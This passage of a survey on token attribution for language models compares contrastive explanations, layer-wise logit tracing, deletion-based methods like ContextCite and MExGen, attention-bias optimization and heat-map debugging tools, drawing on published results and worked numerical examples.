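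Suppose x is (3.2, 4.1) and there are three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A sparse solution uses only the last direction, scaled by 5, which gives (3, 4) and leaves an error of (0.2, 0.1). If the gradient of the logit with respect to x is (1, −1), the active feature scores 5 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −1 and the error scores 0.1. The two unused features score zero.

Sparse features bring back a useful property of the bag-of-words model, where absent words contribute nothing. The list of candidates is short before anyone calculates a gradient. But the narrower attribution comes from the representation and doesn't show that the model uses those features. If the reconstruction error has a large score, the short list leaves out much of the explanation.

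In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the idea from a single vector to a whole prompt with attribution graphs. They trained sparse features to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Each graph has a node for every active feature, input token, leftover error and likely output. For that prompt, they treat the attention weights and the normalization as constants, as in the adapted form of LRP. This makes the direct effect of one feature on a later one linear, so they can calculate it exactly and draw it as an edge. To make the graph readable, they add up each node's influence on the output along all routes and remove the nodes and edges with the least influence.

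Pruning makes the graph smaller but discards many small influences, which may matter together. The error nodes show where the features fail to reproduce the model, but not why. Because the attention weights are constants, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. The two-token example has the same limitation, since token B got no credit for drawing attention away from A.

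Even with a graph of features, a person who can edit only the prompt must still find out which words to replace to change the output. A feature for negative opinions, for example, may be active because of any of a dozen words.

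## Does a more precise choice of the output to explain help?

Most of the methods so far explain the logit of a single token, but a language model often has tens of thousands of logits. Much of what raises one token's logit also raises many others, and an attribution of that logit includes these shared influences.

### Evidence that many words share

After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that gradient times input tends to give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That is partly right, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" also raises the logits of "crying" and "walking", so it can't explain why the model preferred "barking" to them. Position can have a similar effect, for instance if the start of a sentence raises the logits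 of all capitalised words.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a token adds 5 to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, but the token still gets a large score for the "barking" logit. This part of the spread comes from the choice of output, so a better path or backward pass won't remove it.

### Subtracting an alternative

Yin and Neubig instead ask why the model predicted one word rather than another. The user picks the alternative, called the foil, and the program takes the gradient of the difference between the two logits:

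contrastive gradient = ∇(z_target − z_foil).

The contrastive version of gradient times input is the dot product of the contrastive gradient and a token's embedding. It equals the token's score for the target minus its score for the foil. The table gives invented scores for "The keys to the cabinet are", with "is" as the foil.

| Token | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
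| the (before "cabinet") | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| keys | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| cabinet | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The plain ranking for "are" puts "the" first, because "the" makes a verb likely at this point. It does about the same for "is", so its score for the difference between "are" and "is" is almost zero. "Keys" ranks first for the difference, and its share of the total absolute score rises from 35% to 67%. The singular noun "cabinet" favours "is", although its score for "are" alone was positive.

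With the gradient norm, the two words' gradients have to be subtracted before the norm is taken. If a token's gradients for the two words are (3, 4) and (4, 3), both have a length of 5, so subtracting the lengths gives zero, but the difference of the gradients is (−1, 1), with a length of about 1.4. Subtraction removes noise that both gradients share, but a noise floor remains. If the noise in the two gradients is independent and equally strong, their difference has about 40% more noise than either gradient alone.

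Yin and Neubig also give examples from translation. In one, a model is translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French and has written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener". Its next word is the formal "votre". The plain attribution highlights only English words, which don't indicate formality. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the attribution also highlights "Vous" and "pouvez".

### The gradient of a log-probability is already a contrast

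A user who doesn't want to name a foil can explain the logarithm of the word's probability instead of its logit. For a target word t,

ln p_t = z_t − ln Σᵥ exp(zᵥ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability, so

∇ ln p_t = ∇z_t − Σᵥ pᵥ∇zᵥ = Σᵥ pᵥ(∇z_t − ∇zᵥ).

The second form holds because the probabilities add up to 1. It averages the contrasts with every word in the vocabulary, weighted by each word's probability, so anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out.

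Suppose that "are" has a probability of 80% and "is" has the other 20%. The scores for the log-probability are then −0.02 for "the", 0.24 for "keys" and −0.10 for "cabinet". These are the contrastive scores multiplied by 0.2, so the ranking and the shares are the same. When many words are plausible, the average over them combines several contrasts. For "barking", it might combine what rules out "jumping" with what rules out "eating", and using one foil at a time can separate the two.

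In the two-class classifiers discussed earlier, plain gradients ranked the tokens the same way for the logit and the probability, but with a large vocabulary the two rankings can differ a lot.

### Tests with grammar and with people

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on sentence pairs from BLiMP, in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". For each pair, a rule marks the word that determines which sentence is correct, here "Katherine". They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked marked word, averaged over the sentences. A method that always ranks a marked word first scores 1. The next table averages their published results over 11 sets of sentences. Erasure replaces one token at a time with zeros and measures the change in the output.

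| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Contrast helps every method on average, but mostly by a few hundredths. Ranking the words at random does well because the sentences have only a few words. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input is no better than random ranking, and it does worse than the non-contrastive version in 8 of the 11 sets.

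On GPT-2, the contrastive version does worse than the plain version in four sets. In all four, the deciding word usually comes directly before the target, as in "this mouse", so the plain version's tendency to favour the last word happens to give the right answer. In one of these sets, the plain version scores 0.98 and the contrastive version scores 0.51. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods, contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the target, where a reader is also less likely to guess it.

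They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had assigned a higher probability. The students gave 4,000 answers, and in half of the examples the wrong word had the higher probability.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
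| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 points (p = 0.050), so the evidence for even this small gain is borderline. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer most needs an explanation, the students did little better than chance with any method. The ratings for erasure rose far more than accuracy did, so people may find an explanation useful without learning much from it.

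### Following contributions through the layers

If the scores for both words are unreliable, subtracting one from the other won't make them reliable. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) replace the gradient with the sum of what each layer adds to a word's logit, which works because the last map, from the hidden state to the logits, is linear. An attention layer's contribution splits further into one part for each position the layer reads from.

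Their simpler method, Logit, adds up these parts over all the attention layers and credits each position's total to the token there. But after the first layer, a position holds a mixture of tokens. Their second method, ALTI-Logit, estimates the mixture and divides the credit accordingly. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second. "Upon" therefore receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

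A contrastive score subtracts the result for the foil. Both methods treat the attention weights as fixed, so a word gets no credit for influencing them. They also leave out what the feed-forward layers add to the logit.

Ferrando and colleagues tested contrastive versions of all the methods on nine of the BLiMP sets and two further tasks. The first task uses longer sentences in which other nouns differ in number from the subject. The second uses sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the model should predict "Evelyn". The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 XL. Each of the first two columns is an average over several sets.

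| Contrastive method | BLiMP | Longer sentences | Repeated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Logit | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Every method here uses the same contrast, so the large differences come from how each one assigns credit. Tracking the mixture helps most in the longer sentences, where the deciding word is on average 8 to 16 tokens away. Contrastive gradient times input does no better than a random order on BLiMP and worse than random on the names. On GPT-2 Small, it scores below random on 9 of the 14 sets. Yin and Neubig's figures for GPT-2 on the same nine BLiMP sets average 0.61, and Ferrando and colleagues don't explain why their own figures differ.

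These tests, like Ding and Koehn's, assume that the model relies on the word that grammar requires. Ferrando and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that when GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong word, the words that should have decided the choice contributed less to the logit difference. But the contributions are parts of that difference, so they would tend to be smaller in those cases anyway. The paper recommends using the method alongside others for debugging.

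### Explaining the whole predicted distribution

Naming a foil is awkward when many continuations would be acceptable, as in translation. *Jacobian Scopes* can explain the whole predicted distribution instead. Let y be the final vector, from which the last linear map calculates every logit, and let v be a fixed direction in the same space. A token's score is the norm of the gradient of v·y with respect to its embedding, and one backward pass gives the scores of all tokens. The choice of v determines what the scores explain:

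- Semantic Scope uses the target word's row of the last linear map. Then v·y is the word's logit, and the score is the ordinary gradient norm.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y alters the predicted distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so the scores show which tokens affect the model's confidence.

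The gradient of the change in the distribution would be useless here. That change is zero for the actual text and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Fisher Scope therefore uses second derivatives, which are available directly from the probabilities:

F = Σᵥ pᵥ(wᵥ − w̄)(wᵥ − w̄)ᵀ,

where wᵥ is the row for word v and w̄ is the average row, weighted by probability. The direction it needs is the leading eigenvector of F. As with the log-probability, subtracting the average removes whatever all the words share. If "are" and "is" are the only candidates, the direction is the difference between their two rows, and Fisher Scope ranks the tokens exactly as the contrastive gradient norm does.

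The paper tested this on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 story passages whose last word depends on the wider context and 1,000 translations from German to English. It replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the average fall in the log-probability of the right word, where a larger fall is better. The table gives four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

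| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input (unsigned) | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.20 |

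The best Scope significantly beat the best existing method in 10 of the 12 combinations, although the paper chose the best of each using the same passages it compared them on. Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in v. Fisher Scope did better in all 12 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.14, so a more precise choice of output helps a little on its own.

The paper describes it as surprising that methods which ignore the right word do better at finding the tokens on which its probability depends. This may be because, by the formula for the log-probability, the right word's probability also depends on the logits of other words, which Semantic Scope ignores. The gradient of the log-probability also accounts for those logits, but the paper doesn't include it in the comparison, so it is unclear whether the whole distribution is needed. All three Scopes are also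 unsigned norms, so they keep the noise floor.

### Answers that take several steps

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an attribution of the answer gives much of the score to those intermediate steps. Researchers commonly discard the scores for these steps and keep only those for the prompt, which can hide a sentence that the model used early on.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass this credit back to the prompt. Their framework, CAGE, works with any attribution method:

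1. Score every earlier token, in the prompt and in the generated text, for its contribution to each generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
3. Replace the credit that a generated token holds with credit for the tokens that produced it, and continue until all of it has reached the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P₁ and P₂, and the model writes an intermediate step and then an answer. The step depends 80% on P₁ and 20% on P₂. The answer depends 10% on P₁, 30% on P₂ and 60% on the step. The direct scores rank P₂ above P₁, 0.3 to 0.1. CAGE reverses the order, giving P₁ a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and P₂ 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. If A is the table of normalised scores and I is the identity matrix, A(I − A)⁻¹ gives the result for all tokens at once.

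Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring whole sentences. In one test, they inserted the line "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and explained the final answer. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. For a method that removes one sentence at a time, CAGE raised coverage on Qwen 3 8B from 0.23 to 0.43. For integrated gradients on the same model, coverage stayed at 0.58. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But an even spread over the relevant sentences scores well on this measure even if the model relied on one more than the others.

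They also deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. This is stronger evidence, but it concerns whole sentences, so a reader still has to find the deciding word within a sentence.

Setting negative scores to zero also has a drawback, because a sentence that counts against the answer gets no score at that step. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and left out the normalisation, the signs flipped back and forth along the chain and some values grew uncontrollably. Normalisation doesn't remove noise, either. If half the credit at each step goes to irrelevant tokens, only a quarter of the credit reaches relevant tokens along a two-step route. CAGE doesn't specify which output to explain at each step, so one could combine it with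 a contrastive score.

### Who picks the alternative?

The user's choice of foil affects which words stand out. In the first example, "dog" stands out if the foil for "barking" is "crying", and "stop" stands out if the foil is "walking". Someone who wanted to show that a model ignores a certain word could try several foils and report only the one that gives that word a low score.

The usual reply is that every causal question has a contrast, whether or not anyone states it. Yin and Neubig take the idea from a 1990 paper by the philosopher Peter Lipton, *Contrastive Explanation*. Deleting a word compares the text with a shorter one, integrated gradients compares it with a baseline, and the log-probability compares the predicted word with the model's other candidates. A plain logit has no rival word, which is why "from" scores so highly for "barking". Leaving out the foil therefore doesn't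 make an attribution neutral. "Dog" and "stop" are correct answers to different questions. A reader can interpret them only if the report names the foil.

The exact choice of foil may matter less than it seems. Yin and Neubig calculated contrastive attributions for frequent target words against each of 10,000 foils, then grouped the foils whose attributions were similar. For "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself", so any of these would give much the same explanation. For "black", colours formed one group and nationalities another, and switching the foil from a colour to a nationality changes the question from which colour to which kind of person.

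A foil that the model would never have produced can still mislead. Suppose the target's logit is 10, the foil's is −5, and deleting one token would raise the foil's logit to −1 without affecting the target's. That token's contrastive score, about 4, may be the highest in the text. Yet deleting it would raise the foil's probability only from about 0.00003% to 0.002%, and the prediction would stay the same. The model's second choice, or the answer the user expected, is usually a safer foil. The log-probability gives the unlikely foil almost no weight, so a token that ranks first by contrastive score but near the bottom by its effect on the log-probability probably had little effect on the prediction.

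## Can a cause be isolated well enough to act on?

A developer who wants a different answer has to edit the prompt, so an attribution is useful only if it predicts what an edit will do. A score that predicts the effect of one kind of edit can mispredict the effect of another.

### One word, several effects

In the single-head example "a dull film", the output is −2. The table shows how changes to "dull" affect the output. The two replacements are invented, and both receive the same attention weight as "dull".

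| Change to "dull" | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| Tiny step of length s in its embedding | at most 0.94 × s |
| Deletion | +2 |
| Replacement with "fine", which has a value of 3 | +4 |
| Replacement with "dreary", which has a value of −3 | 0 |

Each row correctly measures a different effect. The gradient norm describes only the first-order effect of changing a word. Deleting the word shows what the model does without it, while the effect of replacing it depends on the new word. Rewriting a whole sentence changes several words at once, and their separate effects may not add up to the total.

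Deletion also shortens the text and can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so part of its effect may come from the damage. A replacement avoids this but adds new information. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all possible replacements instead. If r is the model's response, the score of a token is

A = ln [ P(r | prompt) / Σᵥ P(r | prompt with v in its place) × P(v | rest of the prompt) ],

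where the sum forms the denominator and runs over the vocabulary. The model itself supplies the probability of each replacement v.

Suppose a model answers "negative" with a probability of 95% when a review contains "tedious". Given the rest of the review, the word at that position is "good" with a probability of 50%, "long" with 30% and "tedious" with 20%. The probability of "negative" would be 5% with "good" and 50% with "long". The average, weighted by how likely each word is, is 36.5%, so "tedious" scores ln(0.95/0.365), or about 0.96.

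The score measures what a word adds to what the context already implies. If the rest of the review already made "tedious" 98% likely, the score would be close to zero, even if replacing the word with "good" changed the answer. The score also takes a lot of computation, because it sums over every vocabulary entry. Shilpika and colleagues applied it to eight models but only seven prompts, which is too few to show how well it predicts the effects of edits.

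### When a score is no better than a guess

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. The theorem makes two assumptions about the method and one about the models:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output.
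- The method is linear, so its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each.
- The set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

A model with one input shows why such a method can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input be 1, and compare

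f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both functions rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the real input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But if x rises to 1.2, f₁ rises to 1.2 and f₂ falls to 0.72.

Suppose a developer uses only the score to predict whether raising x will raise the output. Any rule must predict a rise equally often for both models. A rule that predicts a rise 70% of the time is right 70% of the time for f₁ and 30% of the time for f₂. The two rates always add up to 100%, so they average 50%, the same as a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues also treat the general problem as a test between two hypotheses about the model.

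Having more inputs doesn't remove the problem. If the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each token, integrated gradients scores each token by how much its own term changes between the baseline and the text. The score for "tedious" then depends only on the outputs with "tedious" and with the baseline in its place, so it can't be used to predict the output with "exciting".

The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. A trained model may behave more regularly than f₂, and integrated gradients did beat random rankings in many of the removal tests on real models. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the result also applies to neural networks on real data. A developer therefore can't rely on the method's mathematical properties and has to check its predictions on the model in question.

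Some effects can still be predicted despite this result. In a linear model, the score and the distance from the baseline together determine the slope, which predicts the effect of any change. For an infinitesimal change, the plain gradient is exact. It gives 1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂ at x = 1, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. For a larger change, one can run the model on the edited input. For example, one extra run shows what happens if "exciting" replaces "tedious". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this brute-force approach can outperform both SHAP and integrated gradients.

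*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups. This supports testing phrases or sentences as units, although someone still has to choose the right groups.

### Deleting text at random

The simplest intervention is to delete one token at a time and record the change in the output, which takes one run per token. This can miss cues that substitute for one another, such as "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" in the earlier example.

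*ContextCite* (2024) deletes several parts of the text at once. It usually scores sentences, which it calls sources, and works as follows:

1. Draw a random pattern that keeps each source with a fixed probability, and delete the others.
2. Run the model once on the shortened text and calculate the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat this for many patterns, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the pattern.
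5. Use the weight of each source in the linear model as its score.

Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do because they have no upper or lower limit. A rise in probability from 99% to 99.9% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

The linear fit uses a technique called the lasso, which minimizes

average squared error + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where wⱼ is the weight of source j. The second term pushes small weights to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which introduced AT2, points out that this allows a useful fit from fewer runs than there are sources, because a response often depends on only a few of them.

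The lasso penalty can also make an attribution look more concentrated than it should. If a hundred sentences each make a text slightly more formal, the lasso may give most of them zero weight, even though the output depends on all of them. A short list of sources therefore partly reflects the method's assumptions.

*ContextCite* tested the assumption on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. It counted a source as relevant to a sentence of the response if deleting that source alone changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. This test has the same weakness as deleting single tokens. If an article states a fact twice, the test may count neither statement as relevant.

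The random deletions can reveal such repetition. Let q be the probability of keeping a source, and consider the earlier models, min(1, a + b) for redundant cues and ab for joint cues. Without a penalty, the weight of cue a is the average output when a is present minus the average when it is absent.

| Probability of keeping a source | Weight of each redundant cue | Weight of each joint cue |
|---|---|---|
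| q | 1 − q | q |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the method keeps half of the sources (q = 0.5), cues that can replace each other get the same scores as cues that depend on each other, as they do with integrated gradients. But the weights of the two kinds move in opposite directions when q changes, so comparing fits at two values of q could distinguish them. At a low q, however, the language model has to respond to heavily damaged texts, and it may behave differently than it does on the full prompt.

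### From paragraphs down to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that reduces the number of model runs by searching from large units to small ones. It first scores paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. A grammatical analysis finds the phrase boundaries, and the user can exclude parts such as punctuation or a prompt template.

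MExGen can also explain a model that returns only text, as many commercial models do. It scores how similar the response to the shortened text is to the original response. In one example, the question is where Beyoncé was born, and the original text includes "Born and raised in Houston". With that phrase present, the response scores 1.0. Without "and raised", the model answers only that she was born in Houston, and the score falls to 0.4. With the whole phrase gone, the model answers that the information isn't in the context, and the score is 0.01. Gradient methods can't explain text-only models because they need access to the model's internals.

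C-LIME, one of the scoring rules in MExGen, resembles *ContextCite* but deletes only a few units at a time and uses five or ten runs per unit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prefer small deletions because the shortened texts stay closer to the original. Small deletions make the scores more realistic for single edits, but they can hide redundancy. If four adjectives can replace one another and the method never deletes more than two units at once, deleting any of those adjectives will not change the output.

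The search from large to small units has a similar weakness. Suppose two paragraphs contain the same wrong fact. Deleting either one leaves the other, so both may score near zero, and the search moves on to a paragraph that matters less. Deleting pairs of paragraphs would reveal the repetition, and ten paragraphs form only 45 pairs.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed for single deletions in other ways. It can score the text in stages, as MExGen does, replace the target model with a smaller one, or use the smaller one to remove unimportant text first. The smaller the substitute, the less its scores agreed with the target model's. A small model is therefore better suited to choosing candidates than to confirming that one of them is the cause.

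### Changing the attention instead of the text

Some methods change how strongly the model attends to parts of the text without editing it, so every token keeps its position and the sentence stays grammatical. AtMan does this for one token at a time, so it still needs one run per token.

AT2 avoids this extra computation with a linear model that uses each head's attention weights to predict the effect of deleting text. For a new prompt, it needs only the attention weights from a normal run. Training the linear model takes many runs, but a developer has to do it only once, even to explain thousands of responses. However, the scores for a new prompt are predictions, and AT2 doesn't check them by deleting text from that prompt.

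In attention bias optimization (ABO), Zhang and colleagues add a bias αᵢ to the attention score of each token i, in every head and layer, before the softmax. A positive bias shifts attention to that token from the others. In "a dull film", for example, a bias of 1 on "dull" raises its attention weight from 67% to 84% and moves the output from −2 to −2.5.

The method adjusts all the biases to minimize

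−ln P(target | prompt, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ),

where σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The second is a penalty on high biases, and λ, between 0.1 and 1, sets its strength. After 50 to 200 steps, the learned biases become the scores.

Zhang and colleagues developed the method after hiding three contradictory passwords in a text. The model consistently preferred the first. When they increased the bias on the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to about 40% and the model's answer changed, although the first message had determined the original answer. ABO therefore measures which tokens could make the target more probable with extra attention, and these may not be the tokens the model originally relied on.

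The penalty also shapes the result. Raising one bias from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the sum of the sigmoid values, while raising two biases from 0 to 1 adds 0.46. Lowering two biases from 0 to −1 reduces the sum more than lowering one from 0 to −2. The penalty therefore favors a few high biases and many low ones, even if the model relies on many words equally.

This preference can be strong. With 1,000 tokens whose biases are all zero and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 50. If the model already gives the target a probability of 90%, the other term is only about 0.1.

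The result also depends on when the search stops. Subtracting the same amount from every bias lowers the penalty but leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between its inputs. The search can therefore always improve the objective by lowering all the biases together. Zhang and colleagues stop after a fixed maximum number of steps, or earlier if the target's probability settles. They acknowledge that results vary between runs.

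In the hidden-message test, ABO placed a high share of the score on the relevant text, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because the penalty favours concentrated scores. Its lead in the pruning test is better evidence, because that test used only the ranking of tokens by score.

### How many runs each method needs

The next table compares the methods for a 1,000-word prompt of 10 paragraphs, with 5 sentences per paragraph and 20 words per sentence. Each word counts as one token. The figures follow from the descriptions of the methods and, for the deletion methods, leave out the run on the original text.

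| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, with a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 100 points | 100, with backward passes |
| Deleting each word | 1,000 |
| Deleting each pair of words | 499,500 |
| *ContextCite* on sentences | can be fewer than 50 |
| C-LIME on sentences | 250 to 500 |
| Single deletions from paragraph to sentence to word | 35 |
| AtMan | 1,000 |
| AT2 | 1, after training |
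| ABO | 50 to 200, with backward passes |

The search from paragraphs to words takes little computation because it tests 10 paragraphs, then the 5 sentences of one paragraph, then the 20 words of one sentence. It finds at most one sentence, and each further branch requires more computation. Even so, for a single prompt, the direct tests take about as much computation as many of the methods that only estimate their results. The plain gradient takes much less, so it is useful for choosing what to test.

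### Editing the words that score highest

Zhang and colleagues used attributions to change the output of Mistral-7B-Instruct in two experiments. In the first, they took 1,225 prompts known to produce toxic text and looked for the tokens that made toxic words more probable. They replaced those tokens with spaces and measured the toxicity of the next 20 tokens with an automatic classifier.

In the second experiment, they took 5,000 neutral prompts and replaced the single highest-scoring token in each with the word "negative" or "positive". Another classifier then judged the sentiment of the output. The table shows the results of both.

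| Tokens chosen by | Toxicity | Negative outputs after inserting "negative" | Positive outputs after inserting "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.53 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| TDD | 0.36 | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| AT2 | 0.28 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| ABO | 0.24 | 89.7% | 81.5% |

Every method moved the outputs in the intended direction, and ABO moved them furthest. In the second experiment, each method inserted the same word, so the differences between methods must come from where they put it, which is evidence that the choice of token matters.

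Neither experiment includes edits to random words. Putting "negative" almost anywhere in a prompt could make the output more negative, and blanking out any words in a toxic prompt could make the continuation milder. The results therefore show which method did better, but not how much of the change came from finding the right token. The methods also rank differently by task, with AT2 second for toxicity and last for negative sentiment.

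In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 50 word problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had answered wrongly because it misread the question. In one problem, 20% of the 20 students in a dance class choose contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students choose jazz, and the rest choose hip-hop. The model took 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% chose hip-hop. With a positive attention bias on "remaining", it gave the correct answer, 60%. Zhang and colleagues report that the same kind of change corrected 45 of the 50 answers.

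This experiment tests whether more attention to an overlooked word can correct an error, not whether an attribution method can find the word. Zhang and colleagues chose the words by hand after seeing the model's errors. They didn't try biases on other words or report how often the model would have corrected itself on a second attempt without a bias. Because they selected only problems the model had answered wrongly, it would probably get some right on a second attempt if its answers vary from run to run.

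Two of the six published examples also raise doubts about the count. In one, an employee earns 600 a month and receives a yearly increase of 10% of her initial salary. After three increases, she should earn 780 a month, or 9,360 a year, but the supposedly correct answer is 10,541.52. In the other, about friends who ring a doorbell, the final answer is 605 both before and after the change, but the rings in the corrected reading add up to 705.

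*GrAInS*, which changes the model's internal vectors instead of the prompt, tested randomly chosen tokens for comparison, and they produced a smaller improvement. Its steering vectors also worked on new texts. A vector built from one toxicity dataset lowered Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity score on a different dataset from 4.18 to 1.15. In a separate test, steering hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general knowledge questions, which fell from 69.27% to 69.15%.

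A steering vector can work even if the attribution is wrong for many of the 50 texts used to build it, because combining them retains what they have in common. *GrAInS* notes that steering is not formally guaranteed to correct the model's behaviour. When steering failed, the output usually stayed the same or changed too little.

### Debugging a prompt with a heat map

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that colours the words, sentences or paragraphs of a prompt by their gradient scores. The user can edit the prompt, run the model again and see the new scores. The paper presents the scores as useful hints about what to inspect and acknowledges that most such methods don't causally predict a model's behaviour.

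In their first example, a developer asks a model to recommend dishes and includes three worked examples in the prompt. A customer who can't eat eggs asks about quiche, and the model notes the eggs but still calls the dish worth trying. The map gives a high score to a sentence in the second worked example, which explains that onion soup contains onions, a food the customer dislikes. The developer notices that the next line of that example recommends the soup anyway, corrects the line, and runs the model again.

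The highlighted sentence was next to the mistake. A rough ranking can therefore be useful when a person can recognize an error on sight. It is less useful when every sentence looks reasonable, because the developer sees nothing to correct and has to find the cause by testing edits.

A second example shows that a sharper map doesn't always mean a better answer. On an arithmetic problem, the scores were spread evenly over all the earlier results. The developer suspected that the calculation notes in the prompt were distracting the model and removed them. The new map concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the model still got the wrong answer. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the model is probably poor at arithmetic.

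These examples come from small Gemma models, and they show how someone might use the tool rather than how often it helps. Some of its display options could mislead. The tool adds up the token scores in each segment, which favours long sentences when the scores are gradient norms, though Tenney and colleagues say informally that long segments haven't been a major problem in practice. Users can also increase the colour contrast of a diffuse map, which makes some words stand out more without changing their scores.

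*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora et al., 2022) tested whether attributions help people make effective edits. Participants edited hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. They saw highlighted words while learning about the classifier, but not during the final test. Seeing the word weights of a bag-of-words classifier helped them make better edits, but popular attribution methods for individual texts did not help with a BERT classifier, compared with no explanation.

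In the same study, researchers then trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants that model's word weights. With this help, participants did make effective edits to the texts that BERT classified. They may have learned more about the classifier from a general list of influential words than from explanations of individual reviews. They also had to remember what they had learned, so a heat map might still help someone who has it on screen while editing.

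### How neighbouring words affect the reader

Even an accurate heat map can be misread. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed coloured sentences from Wikipedia to 100 laypeople. The participants rated how important one word in each of 150 sentences was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours represented random scores for some participants and SHAP values for others.

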